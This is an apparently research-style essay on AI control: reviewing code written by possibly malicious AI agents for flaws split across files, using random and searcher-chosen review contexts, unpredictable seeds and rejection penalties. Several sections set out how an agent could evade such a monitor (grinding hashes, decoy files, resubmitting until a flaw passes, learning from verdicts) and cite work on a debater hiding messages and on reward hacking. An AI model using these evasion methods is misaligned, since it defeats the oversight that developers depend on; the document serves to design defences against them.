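Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* shows that a flaw that is hard to catch in one context can be easy to catch in another. Given a wide selection of code, the open model Qwen 3.6-plus identified the function behind a known bug in one of eight attempts. When it saw functions one at a time, it matched the best models' explanations in six of eight. Varying the context would help most with such flaws, because some reviews would use a context that makes the flaw easier to catch. It would help less if the flaw's author had already tested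 it alongside randomly chosen code.

### Repeat a context or draw a new one?

For cross-unit flaws, reviewing a new context usually catches more than repeating an old one. In the 361-unit codebase, 20 anchored contexts of 19 units each cover every pair that includes the changed unit. Suppose a system can run 20 reviews and the average recognition rate is 30%. Reviewing each context once catches 30% of the flaws in those pairs. Reviewing ten contexts twice covers only half the pairs and catches 51% of the flaws in them, or about 26% overall. If recognition rates vary as in the beta example, reviewing ten contexts twice catches only 22% overall.

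Reviewing the same context again mostly repeats the first review's successes and failures, whereas a new context can reveal flaws that no review has had a chance to catch. Once the system has covered every pair, it has to repeat pairs to find more flaws, preferably after a new shuffle.

Uniform random draws mix the two. With 1,137 draws, a pair of units has a 95% chance of appearing together at least once and does so about three times on average. Those draws catch 59% of two-unit flaws if every flaw has a 30% recognition rate, and 48% if the rates vary as in the beta example.

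Systems that run several reviews often keep only the findings that recur, to limit false alarms. Bugbot's launch version discarded any bug that only one of its eight reviews had found. Paina and colleagues found that such a rule raises precision but reduces the number of real bugs reported. The loss is greatest for flaws that are hard to catch. If each review has a 10% chance of catching a flaw, the flaw has a 57% chance of appearing in at least one of eight reviews, but only a 19% chance of appearing in two or more.

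The rule of requiring two reports is even less suitable when each review has a different context. In a sweep that brings every pair of units together exactly once, only one review can recognise a given two-unit flaw, so the rule would discard every correct report of such a flaw. A verification step, such as the one in Anthropic's Code Review, is a better filter here because it does not depend on another reviewer finding the flaw.

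## Can a second model find the most suspicious combinations?

A searcher can consider a whole codebase at once if it works from short notes instead of the full code. At 150 tokens per unit, notes on all 361 units of the example codebase take up about 54,000 tokens, slightly less than one context of 19 full units. The searcher can then look for units that seem likely to cause trouble together and have the reviewer read their code. The searcher will overlook a flaw if the notes leave out the detail needed to spot it.

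### How a searcher works

The theatre's booking program, in which nobody checks the number of seats, illustrates the steps.

1. A model summarises each unit. The web form collects the number of seats and passes it on. The payment file multiplies it by the price and charges the card.
2. The model records what each unit guarantees to the rest of the program and what it assumes. The form guarantees nothing about the number of seats, while the payment file assumes that it is at least one.
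3. The searcher compares these records and proposes a way for particular units to fail together. Here it might suggest that a customer could order minus two seats.
4. The system fetches the full code of the units in the proposal.
5. The searcher reads the code and scores the proposal by how likely the failure is and how much harm it would do.
6. The system passes the combinations with the highest scores to the reviewer.

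A dishonest author can interfere with the second step. In each file of the booking program, the author claims in a comment that the other file checks the number. If the model copies those comments into its records as guarantees, the searcher will find no gap. The records should therefore separate what the code enforces from what the author claims in comments. The comments are then evidence against the author, because each file relies on the other for the same check.

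Later searches take less computation than the first because the model only has to update the changed unit's record and compare it with the other 360. Developers can also tell the searcher to act as a penetration tester, an instruction that made most reviewers in MOSAIC-Bench miss far fewer flaws.

### Narrowing the search

The example codebase has 64,980 pairs of units and 7,775,940 triples. A searcher that read the full code of every pair would read each unit 360 times, for a total of 390 million tokens. Reading every triple would take 70 billion tokens. The searcher therefore has to discard most combinations before it reads any code.

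One way to do so is data-flow analysis, which traces where a program's values come from and where they go. The searcher keeps a pair of units if a value from one can reach the other, or if they share state, meaning they use the same variable, file, database table or setting. If each unit is linked to ten others in either of these ways, 1,805 pairs remain, less than 3% of the total. At most 16,245 triples, or about 0.2%, have links that connect all three units.

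Security tools often narrow the search further by looking only for paths from a source, where outside data enters the program, to a sink, where that data could do damage. According to *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), one such tool, RepoAudit, starts at a source, uses a language model to identify which calling or called functions matter, and follows the path until it reaches a sink. A model then checks the result. In the booking program, the web form is the source and the card charge is the sink.

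If the searcher discards combinations that seem unlinked, any pair whose link it misses has no chance of being reviewed. For example, a program may construct the name of a shared file only while it runs, so analyzing the source code can't show that two units use the same file. Honest programmers sometimes write code like this, and a malicious author could do so on purpose. The searcher can treat any name it can't determine as a possible link to every other unit, but it then has many more pairs to consider.

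### What working systems find

Even a crude ranking can direct a productive search. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used one of its models to look for unknown vulnerabilities. The model first rates each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants might get a 1, and one that parses raw data from the internet or handles logins might get a 5. The system assigns each agent a different file, starting with the highest rated, which stops hundreds of agents from finding the same bug. The agents can run the project to test their suspicions. A final agent checks whether each reported bug is real and important.

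A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw that combined two mistakes in the code for acknowledging network data. The first, a missing check on the start of a range, was normally harmless. The second seemed impossible to trigger because it required one number to be both below one value and above another. With the first mistake in place, an attacker could crash the machine by choosing a number so extreme that the comparisons wrongly showed both conditions to be true.

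The ranking did not have to identify that combination, since both mistakes were in the code for a single networking feature. Anthropic's method rates files one at a time and leaves each agent to find what else is relevant. An author could exploit this by putting part of a flaw in a file that looks like a list of constants. An agent assigned to the file with the other part might still open the first file, but the ranking would give it no reason to.

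Agents often fail to gather all the code they need, even when they know what problem they are solving. For *ContextBench*, human experts marked the code needed for each of 1,136 tasks, an average of four files per task. On a subset of 500 tasks, five agents built on GPT-5 retrieved an average of 61% to 73% of the necessary files, and 34% to 71% of the files they retrieved were relevant. An agent with an independent 70% chance of finding each file would find both files in a pair 49% of the time and all three in a triple 34% of the time.

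The models in this test date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. A searcher's task is harder in one respect, because it has no description of a known problem to start from, but once it names the units in a proposal, the system can fetch them without a search. Choosing files deliberately seems to help. In Qin and Xie's pilot, agents that started on files from a retrieval method selected files more accurately and explored less afterwards than agents that started on random files.

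False alarms are a serious problem for tools that search whole projects. Li and colleagues compared five specialised tools based on language models, two general coding agents (Codex and Claude Code) and four traditional analysers. The general agents found the largest share of 265 known vulnerabilities. The researchers then examined 6,442 warnings from runs on 24 active projects, including warnings from the traditional analysers, and classified 5,896 (92%) as false. The rate varied widely between tools. Among the warnings from the most precise tool for each language group, 9% were false in C and C++ and 32% in Java.

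In 63% of the false warnings, the tool misclassified the role of a piece of code, for instance by treating a safe operation as dangerous. In another 15%, it failed to track what happened in other functions. Detection improved substantially when the researchers gave tools precise specifications of a project's own functions. This supports recording what each unit guarantees and assumes, as long as the records are accurate. The most expensive run, with the old Claude Sonnet 3.5, cost $1,248 for one project.

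A searcher can also combine several signs of trouble that are each too weak to justify a review. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built to catch attackers who split a harmful task across many user accounts. A small model scores how suspicious each request is. The system then embeds the request by meaning and adds it to the most similar existing cluster, or starts a new cluster if none is similar enough. When a cluster has enough suspicious requests from different sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together. The monitor adds negligible delay for about 99% of traffic.

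When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by ten to one, the monitor detected 81% to 87% of attacks while wrongly blocking 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor that judged each conversation separately detected 75% at a similar error rate. At a hundred to one, the monitor detected 66% of attacks and the ordinary monitor detected 55%, with each blocking 1.5% of harmless conversations.

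The monitor depends on the parts of an attack resembling each other, but the two halves of a cross-unit flaw may have little in common. One could be in a web form and the other in a payment file. A searcher for code would do better to group units by what they exchange or share. It could then combine weak signs of a flaw along a path, such as an unchecked input in one file and an unstated assumption in another.

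### Showing a limited judge the decisive evidence

Research on supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors provides theoretical support for a searcher. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI agents debate a question in front of a human judge, who decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. If the question involves something too large for the judge to view in full, such as an enormous image, the agents can reveal small parts of it.

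In the experiment, a program acted as the judge and saw only a few pixels of each picture of a handwritten digit. Given six random pixels from the digit, it identified 59.4% of digits correctly. Two agents then took turns choosing the pixels, with an honest agent arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge sided with the honest agent 88.9% of the time. With four pixels instead of six, it identified 48.2% of digits correctly from random pixels and sided with the honest agent 85.2% of the time.

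The judge saw the same number of pixels either way, so the experiment resembles a comparison of random and chosen contexts. But the honest agent knew the right answer and could test its moves on a copy of the judge, whereas a searcher doesn't know whether the code contains a flaw. The rules also helped the honest agent by making the liar choose one wrong digit in advance. When any mistake by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest agent won only 74.4% of debates with six pixels.

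The theoretical argument for code is that one flawed pair is enough to refute the claim that none of the codebase's 64,980 pairs is flawed. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. One debater writes down every step of a long computation, and the other either accepts it or points to an error. The judge checks only the disputed step. For a computation of *s* steps, the judge has to read about log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, most of which identify the step to check.

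Debate can also continue for several rounds. In the booking program, a searcher might claim that no file checks the number of seats. A defender could answer that a third file does, before the payment file runs. The searcher might then point out that group bookings bypass the third file. Irving and colleagues show that, in an idealised model, a judge with limited computing time can settle far harder questions by judging a debate than by checking an answer alone.

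These results rest on strong assumptions. The judge has to be able to evaluate the final point. The evidence has to be genuine, which is easy to ensure for code because the system can fetch the units itself. The debaters also need to be about equally capable, since a much stronger liar could make claims that its opponent can't refute. Finally, one debater's win must be the other's loss, so that each has a reason to expose the other's errors. This assumption would fail if the searcher and the author cooperated.

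### What later research changed

The original theory also assumed that an honest debater could do an impractical amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions of debate in which the honest debater's number of steps grows only polynomially with problem size, even if its opponent uses exponentially many.

A more serious problem appeared in experiments with human debaters. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, report that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can only say that each step has a small chance of being the mistake. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge may be able to trust an argument only if checking random parts of it would probably expose a flaw if there were one.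 *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) tries to reduce the problem by having the second debater estimate the probability that each part is correct rather than identify the wrong one.

The same limit applies to code. An author may be able to write a flaw that no available searcher can find, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code is safe. The dependable protection is then the chance that random sampling selects the right units together.

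Tests with language models suggest when a searcher will help. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems, with or without comments from a critic. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two. It helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable, so a searcher may not need to argue for its proposals after submitting them.

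A judge can also become less accurate after hearing a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that human judges' accuracy on questions about unfamiliar technology rose from 41% to 58%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

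Another risk is that a searcher rewarded whenever the reviewer reports a flaw could learn to write alarming descriptions of harmless code. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions before a weaker judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic learned to write much longer comments and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Developers can reduce the risk by limiting the searcher to a short, specific claim and rewarding it only for flaws that a separate test confirms.

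### How an author could get past the searcher

An author with a copy of the searcher can keep rewriting a flaw until its score is too low for review. If the system reviews only the highest-scoring combinations, this reduces the chance of detection to zero, as with any policy the author can predict. Randomness in a language model's answers doesn't prevent this, because the author can run the searcher many times and choose a version that rarely scores highly.

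The author could also create decoys. Every unit belongs to 360 pairs, so one harmless file that looks alarming can raise the scores of all 360 and push the real flaw off the list. The system can limit the damage by capping how many searcher contexts any unit may appear in.

Shared blind spots are harder to address. If the searcher and the author are the same model, code that looks innocent to the author may look innocent to the searcher too. Using another company's model helps only partly, given that all eight models Yang and colleagues tested missed the same 23 vulnerabilities. The searcher and the reviewer can also miss the same flaw.

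The searcher may also be untrustworthy. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows mathematically that a debater can win while pursuing a hidden aim through its choice of what to report. In the paper's model, the debater slightly biases its estimates to convey information about an unrelated question. The biases are too small to change the verdict, but the information accumulates over many rounds. An untrustworthy searcher would have even more freedom. It could build a good record by reporting real but minor flaws, and never propose the combination its ally planted.

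Developers can plant flaws to test whether the searcher finds them. This would expose an incompetent searcher, but a dishonest one might recognise the tests and report only those flaws. The system therefore needs some reviews that the searcher can't influence.

### Why the highest score is misleading

Some clean code will look suspicious by chance, and the more combinations a searcher scores, the more suspicious the worst-looking one will look. Suppose the scores of clean combinations differ only by independent, normally distributed noise. The table shows what to expect when no combination contains a flaw, with scores in standard deviations above the average.

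| Combinations scored | Expected highest score | Expected number above 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,805 linked pairs | 3.4 | 2 |
| All 64,980 pairs | 4.3 | 88 |
| All 7,775,940 triples | 5.3 | about 10,500 |

A score of 4.3 is ordinary for the highest of 64,980 pairs, though it would be remarkable for a pair chosen in advance. Suppose exactly one pair is flawed, and its score averages 3 with the same amount of noise as the others. A score of 4.3 is then exp(3 × 4.3 − 3²/2), or about 4,400, times as likely to come from that pair as from any particular clean one. But there are 64,979 clean pairs, so a pair with this score has only about a 6% chance of being the flawed one.

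Scoring the top candidates again in a fresh session removes much of the noise. The clean pairs reached the top partly by luck, so their second scores will average zero, while the flawed pair's will still average 3. But this only helps if the flawed pair is among the candidates rescored. It has about a 52% chance of being in the top 100 and about an 80% chance of being in the top 1,000.

Real scores are unlikely to be independent. Pairs that share an alarming file will tend to score highly together. Rescoring also doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes every time, such as the false database report that appeared in all 25 runs in the Snyk test. The reviewer should therefore receive the searcher's claim without its score and check the claim against the code.

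### Keeping a minimum chance for every pair

The main answer to these objections is to give the searcher only part of the review budget. Suppose a system can run ten anchored reviews after each change. It randomly divides the rest of the codebase into 20 groups of 18 units and uses five of those groups as the contexts for five reviews. The searcher selects the contexts for the other five. Every pair that includes the changed unit then has at least a 5/20, or 25%, chance of being reviewed together, even if the searcher is useless or dishonest.

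If the searcher's contexts include the other half of a flaw with probability *h*, the co-occurrence probability is

0.25 + 0.75 × *h*

Suppose the searcher finds the other half of an accidental flaw 80% of the time with five contexts and 90% with ten. An author who knows how the searcher works can reduce both rates to zero.

| Use of ten reviews | Accidental flaw | Flaw designed to evade the searcher |
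|---|---|---|
| Ten random groups | 50% | 50% |
| Five random groups and five searcher contexts | 85% | 25% |
| Ten searcher contexts | 90% | 0% |

The mixture does five percentage points worse than the searcher alone on accidental flaws and 25 points better on flaws designed to evade the searcher. If all flaws do equal harm, the mixture brings the most flaws together when between about 17% and 58% of them are designed to evade the searcher. The searcher alone does better below that range, and random groups do better above it. Planted flaws probably do more harm than accidental ones, which is a reason to use more random groups than the number of planted flaws alone would justify.

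These figures are the chances that the units appear together. If the reviewer recognizes the flaw 60% of the time when they do, the 25% floor guarantees only a 15% chance of detection, and less if the author has tested the flaw on the reviewer.

The system has to choose the random groups without input from the searcher. The searcher can then skip the 90 units already under review and use its own contexts for other units. This can only raise the remaining pairs' chance of review, and it leaves the floor unchanged.

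The floor is much lower for flaws that need more units. For a triple that includes the changed unit, the other two units share a group with probability 17/359, and the system reviews that group with probability 1/4, so the floor is about 1.2%. Raising it to 25% would take at least 106 reviews per change. A searcher can propose the whole triple at once, so it can help most where random sampling is weakest. To evade the searcher, an author has to keep the program working while splitting the flaw into parts with no visible data flow, shared state or mismatched assumption among them.

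## How can the draw be kept unpredictable?

Developers can publish their selection policy safely if the author learns nothing about the draw until the code is final. The system must therefore freeze the code, then draw the contexts and run the reviews before telling the author anything.

### The order of events

The system freezes the code by recording exactly which version it will review. A cryptographic hash can identify that version with little computation. It is a short string computed from a file or a whole codebase, and any change to the code, even an extra space, produces a different one. The record should also cover how the codebase is divided into units, the program that selects contexts, the number of contexts and the reviewer's instructions, because anyone who could change one of these after the draw could change the result.

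The system then obtains a *seed*, a random number that the selection program uses to choose the contexts. After the review, the system either merges or rejects the frozen version. Any later edit needs a new freeze and a new draw. Otherwise the author could get a harmless version approved and add the flaw afterwards.

When changes arrive together, the system has to queue them and review each one against a codebase that includes those ahead of it. Suppose both files of the theatre's booking program check the number of seats, and the author submits two changes on the same day. One removes the check from the web form and the other removes it from the payment file. If the system freezes both changes against yesterday's codebase, each reviewer sees one check still in place, and neither can see that merging both changes leaves no check at all.

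Election officials already work in this order. In a risk-limiting audit, they compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the reported results, adding ballots until the evidence for the reported outcome is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) sets out a timetable that could be applied to code with few changes.

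| Colorado's audit | Equivalent in code review |
|---|---|
| At least 32 days before the election, the state publishes the risk limit | Publish the selection policy |
| On day 10 after the election, counties hash and upload their vote records | Freeze the code and record its hash |
| On day 13, members of the public roll a ten-sided die at least 20 times to make the seed | Draw the contexts |
| Auditors check the seals on the ballot boxes and compare ballots with records | Check the hash and run the reviews |
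| If the evidence is too weak, the state draws more ballots | Draw more contexts |

The gap between day 10 and day 13 prevents a dishonest official from correcting only the records that auditors will check. Colorado has run these audits in every election since November 2017. In November 2026, state employees in Georgia rolled 20 dice to start audits in 20 counties (WSB-TV, *Georgia election 2026*, 2026). Texas began its first mandatory audit the following week, also with 20 dice (Radcliffe, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*, 2026). Sixteen states use the method.

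### Where the seed comes from

A code monitor runs too often for someone to roll dice for each draw. It could instead use a secret random number generator, a public source of random numbers or a hash of the submitted code.

| Seed | Can the author test versions in private? | Can outsiders check the draw? |
|---|---|---|
| Secret generator | No, unless the seed leaks | Only if the operator reveals the seed later |
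| Public beacon, read after the freeze | No | Yes |
| Hash of the submitted code | Yes | Yes |

A secret generator keeps the contexts hidden even while the review is running. It has to be beyond the reach of the code's author, which is harder to ensure when the author is an agent with access to the company's computers. The generator should therefore run on a separate system, and the seed shouldn't appear in any log that coding agents can read. A secret generator also requires trust in its operator, because a developer with a deadline could discard a draw that led to a rejection and run another without outsiders knowing.

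A randomness beacon removes that suspicion by publishing a new random number at regular times. The US standards institute NIST runs one that publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Each value is signed and includes a hash of the previous one, so even the operator can't rewrite an old value unnoticed. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* credits the cryptographer Ron Rivest with pointing out that such a service could help audit voting machines. The beacon is partly meant to prevent auditors from biasing a selection and to keep the people they audit from knowing it in advance. Another beacon, drand, combines contributions from a group of organisations.

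NIST's *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* gives a procedure for using a randomness beacon. The user writes a statement that specifies the beacon, the exact time of the value to be used, the items to sample from, the sampling program and what will happen if the beacon fails, then publishes a hash of the statement. When the value appears, the user hashes it together with the hash of the statement to get the seed. Without a published statement, someone could try the values from many times and keep the one that suited them, so NIST recommends using noon by default.

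For code review, the statement would include the hash of the frozen code and name a beacon value due a few minutes later. The author could still predict the draw if a compromised beacon leaked its values early. NIST describes a way to reduce this risk by combining two beacons, which is secure as long as one of them is honest.

One disadvantage of a beacon is that its values are public as soon as they appear, so the author can work out the contexts before the reviewer has finished. The author can't change the frozen code, but might withdraw it whenever a context contains the whole flaw, and try again later. If withdrawal has no penalty, even a perfect reviewer will never reject the flaw. The system should therefore finish every review once the contexts are drawn, and treat a flaw in a withdrawn submission like any other.

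### Grinding through hashes

If the seed is the hash of the submitted code, the author can calculate it and predict the draw. Rewording a comment changes the hash and therefore the set of contexts, so the author can keep rewording in private until the contexts miss the flaw. The advantages of this seed are that it needs no outside service and anyone can check the result.

In a proof-of-stake blockchain, the system picks a participant at random to add the next block of transactions, favoring those who hold more of the currency. *Don't Mine, Wait in Line* (2018) explains that the first proposals used the hash of the previous block as the seed for this draw. The participant who built that block could try many combinations of transactions and publish the one that made them win again, which blockchain designers call *grinding*.

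Grinding is even easier for an author of code, because most draws miss the flaw. If the hash selects five of the 20 groups in an anchored review of the example codebase, the draw misses the flaw in three-quarters of versions, and the author needs an average of 1.33 tries. If it selects 19 of the 20, the author needs an average of 20 tries. Even if the draw missed the flaw in only one version in a million, a computer could find such a version quickly.

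The remedies used in blockchains help less here. *Proof-of-Stake Longest Chain Protocols* (2019) leaves the content of the previous block out of the hash, so varying that content doesn't change the result. A code monitor could likewise hash only the serial number of each change, but the programmer could then calculate the draw before writing the code. *Private Attacks in Longest Chain Proof-of-stake Protocols with Single Secret Leader Elections* (2021) describes the same dilemma for seeds that come from the blockchain itself, where updating the seed more often makes it less predictable but more vulnerable to grinding.

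Another remedy is to make each try slow. IOG's *Introducing Ouroboros Phalanx* describes a proposal for the Cardano blockchain that uses verifiable delay functions, which are calculations that take a long time even with many computers. This works when an attacker needs a huge number of tries, but a one-hour wait per try would delay an author who needs 1.33 tries on average by only 80 minutes.

Hashing the code together with a secret key prevents the author from privately trying versions until one gets a favorable draw. Without the key, the author can only test a new version by submitting it.

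### Why a rejection has to cost something

An unpredictable draw protects the code against a single submission, but an author who can resubmit gets a new draw each time. Suppose that each submission has an independent 25% chance of being caught and that a rejection costs the author nothing. The chance that at least one of four submissions gets through is

1 − 0.25⁴ = 99.6%

A better reviewer only delays an author who can keep submitting. If the reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each submission, the chance that at least one gets through is 34% after four submissions and 90% after 22.

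Ending the author's access to the code after the first rejection makes it much harder to get many flaws through. If each flaw has a 25% chance of being rejected, a single flaw still gets through 75% of the time, but an author who needs all ten of ten separate flaws accepted succeeds only 5.6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). Limiting the number of attempts does much less, since even two attempts at a flaw give a 94% chance of success.

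A gentler response is to review all 20 groups, instead of five, for each submission an author makes after a first rejection. If the reviewer recognised every flaw it saw, the chance of at least one of four attempts getting through would fall from 99.6% to 75%, the same as for a single attempt. If it recognised only 60% of flaws, the chance would still be about 97%, because even a full review would miss the other 40%. Repeated rejections therefore have to lead to something other than more review, such as an investigation by a person.

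An agent's number of rejections is also evidence of whether it is malicious. Suppose that one agent in 1,000 is malicious and plants a flaw in every submission, with a 25% chance of being caught each time. Suppose also that the reviewer catches a similar mistake in 1% of honest agents' submissions. One rejection then raises the probability that an agent is malicious from 0.1% to 2.4%. A second in a row raises it to 38%, and a third to 94%.

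This calculation treats rejections as independent, but an honest agent that resubmits code after a false alarm may well trigger the same one again. The system should therefore count only distinct, confirmed flaws. It should also tie the count to the underlying model and task, since an agent may be able to open a new account or start a new session. An author that rarely plants flaws will look much more like an honest one.

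The system should also keep reviewing changes after it accepts them, using a new draw each time. If each review has an independent 25% chance of catching a flaw, the flaw gets through the first review and ten more only 4.2% of the time. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because a reviewer that misses a flaw once is more likely to miss it again. The system should keep the accepted version and review that too, in case the author has since removed the flaw. Finding a flaw late gives developers a reason to recheck the author's other work, though it can't undo any harm the flaw has done.

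### What a verdict gives away

Each verdict is also a free test of the reviewer. How much the author learns depends on whether the contexts stay hidden.

If a flaw's two units have a 25% chance of appearing together, and the reviewer recognises the flaw 60% of the time when they do, the flaw passes 85% of the time. In 88% of those passes, the reviewer never saw the two units together, so the author learns little from a pass alone about what the reviewer can recognise. An author who can also see the contexts learns much more from the other 12%, where the reviewer saw the whole flaw and missed it, and can then build more flaws of the same kind.

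This is a reason to hide the contexts even after the verdict, which a system can't do if its seed depends only on public information. The system also has to prevent less obvious leaks, such as logs that list the files the reviewer opened.

Rejections are harder to keep secret, because honest authors need to know what to fix. The reviewer's comments can describe the problem and the lines involved without listing what else was in the context. A comment on a flaw that spans several units reveals that those units appeared together, but this doesn't help predict the next draw if the seed is new. The comment also shows that the reviewer recognises that type of flaw, which could prompt a malicious author to try another.

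When a flagged problem looks deliberate, developers could report it to a security team instead of the code's author. They could also release ordinary verdicts in daily batches, which would slow down trial and error but also honest work.

### How financial auditors stay unpredictable

Financial auditors face people who learn from past inspections. In 2010, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) adopted *AS 2301*, a standard for audits of US public companies. It directs auditors to make some of their procedures unpredictable from year to year. They can arrive without notice, change the timing of tests, visit different locations or examine amounts too small for the usual selection rules.

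The international equivalent is the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to financial periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026. It calls unpredictability essential, particularly where employees could use their knowledge of the usual procedures to hide fraud. It also warns that methods that are good at finding errors may not find fraud. Similarly, a context policy that works for accidental bugs may fail against planted ones.

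The international standard is also a useful model for what should follow a rejection. An auditor who finds fraud must decide whether to run more tests and, where relevant, consider the effect on earlier audits. If the fraud led to a misstatement in the accounts, the auditor must also reconsider how far to trust management's statements and the evidence collected so far, given that several people may have colluded. For code, this would mean reopening the same author's previously approved changes and any code that another agent had vouched for.

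### Where the comparisons fail

Unless the system prevents it, an author of code can rewrite it after learning which parts the monitor checked, or replace rejected code with new versions until one passes. In an election, a voter can't change a ballot after learning which ones the auditors checked, and a county can't replace a rejected set of ballots. An election audit can publish its seed and full results at little risk, whereas details of a code review may help the author write the next flaw.

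A small random sample is also much more likely to catch a serious error in an election than in a codebase. The reported margin in the Texas Senate race was 12 percentage points. Moving a vote from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so the result could be wrong only if about 6% or more of the ballots were miscounted. In that case, a random sample of 100 ballots would include at least one miscounted ballot 99.8% of the time. But one flawed pair out of 64,980 can compromise a codebase, and a small sample would probably miss it.

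Financial fraud is a closer match, since managers do adapt. But auditors usually report on a company once a year, while a coding agent may submit many changes a day and run a copy of the reviewer in private. Both auditing standards leave the amount of unpredictability to the auditor's judgment, the international one explicitly, and neither sets a minimum chance that an auditor will examine any particular account. A code monitor can calculate such a minimum and enforce it as a coverage floor. The threat of prosecution may deter a manager. It isn't clear what would deter an AI agent, but taking away its access works even if the threat of losing it doesn't deter the agent.

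### Can a secret draw be checked later?

A public seed lets anyone check the draw, but it also lets the code's author see which contexts will be selected. Keeping the seed secret prevents this, but outsiders then have to trust the operator. A system can get most of both benefits by combining a secret with a public randomness beacon.

1. Before each review, the operator generates a long random secret and publishes its hash.
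2. The author submits the code, and the system freezes it and publishes the code's hash.
3. At a time fixed in advance, the system reads the beacon and hashes its value together with the secret and the code's hash. The result is the seed.
4. The reviewer reads the contexts and the system issues a verdict.
5. Later, the operator gives the secret to an inspector, who checks it against the published hash and recalculates the contexts.

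The author can't calculate the contexts without the secret, and the secret's hash was public before the beacon value appeared, which stops the operator from steering the draw by choosing the secret. If the secret leaks early, the author still can't predict the draw before the freeze, but can work out the contexts once the beacon value is public. Each review needs its own secret so that revealing one doesn't expose the others.

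The operator could still cheat by cancelling an inconvenient review and blaming a technical fault. The system should therefore log every draw, including cancelled ones, and handle failures by rules set in advance.

Developers could let an outside auditor, rather than the public, inspect the secret immediately, and withhold it from coding agents until they replace the reviewer model. If they worry that the operator will refuse to reveal it, they can use drand's timelock encryption, which locks a message until a chosen time and then lets anyone read it. But the operator then can't postpone the release if the old reviewer is still in use.

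Recalculating the contexts shows only that the draw was fair. Under NIST's rules, a program that uses a beacon must give the same output for the same inputs. A selection program can do this if it lists the units in a fixed order. A language-model reviewer may give a different verdict on the same context, so an inspector also needs the original reports and a record of the exact model and instructions that produced them.

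## What do these defences cost in computing and false alarms?

Reviewing a change alongside every other unit in the example codebase costs about $13 with a leading model and 16 cents with a cheap one. The time people spend investigating false alarms can easily cost more, because every extra review may raise one.

### A budget in tokens and dollars

At 57,000 input tokens per context, an anchored sweep, which reviews the changed unit with each of the 20 groups of companions in turn, uses 1.14 million input tokens. A full sweep of 380 contexts uses about 21.7 million. Suppose the reviewer also produces 5,000 output tokens per review for its reasoning and report. At current prices, output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens.

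Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2, a strong model, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap one, at $0.10 and $0.50. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the strong GPT-6.2 Astra at the same rates as Fable, and OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Luna as Anthropic does for Haiku.

| Review | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cheap model | Strong model |
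|---|---|---|---|---|
| One context | 57,000 | 5,000 | $0.008 | $0.66 |
| Anchored sweep, 20 contexts | 1.14 million | 100,000 | $0.16 | $13.12 |
| Full pair sweep, 380 contexts | 21.7 million | 1.9 million | $3.12 | $249 |

A reviewer that produced 20,000 output tokens per context would nearly double these costs. Larger windows can also raise the price, because Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, and a window of 38 units contains 114,000. Without anchoring, a monitor using windows of 38 units has to read half as many tokens as one using windows of 19 for a 95% chance that a given pair appears in the same window, but on Haiku it would cost about twice as much.

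Caching makes it cheaper to reuse the beginning of a recent prompt. With Fable 5.2, storing text for five minutes costs 25% more than ordinary input, and each reuse costs $0.20 per million tokens instead of $8. Caching saves little in an anchored sweep, because the contexts share only the changed unit and the instructions. Caching a 3,000-token unit saves about 3%.

Caching saves more when a system repeats a context, since the second review costs 21 cents instead of 66. Reviewing new contexts catches more flaws per review than repeating old ones, but not necessarily more per dollar. For the price of reviewing 20 contexts once, the system can review 13 of them twice. If every flaw has a 30% recognition rate, the repeated reviews catch 33% of flaws in pairs that include the changed unit, compared with 30% for the single reviews. If recognition rates follow the Beta(0.6, 1.4) distribution, the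 repeated reviews catch 29%.

Caching also makes a searcher cheaper, because its notes on the codebase hardly change between reviews. Reading 54,000 tokens of notes and writing 5,000 tokens of proposals costs 63 cents, or 21 cents if the notes are cached.

A team that pays for a strong model may still get some verdicts from a weaker one. Anthropic routes many cybersecurity queries to less capable models if Fable 5.2's safeguards flag them, and the safeguards might flag a review of suspicious code. Security teams can apply for adjusted safeguards. The monitoring system should record which model produced each verdict.

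### What scans cost in practice

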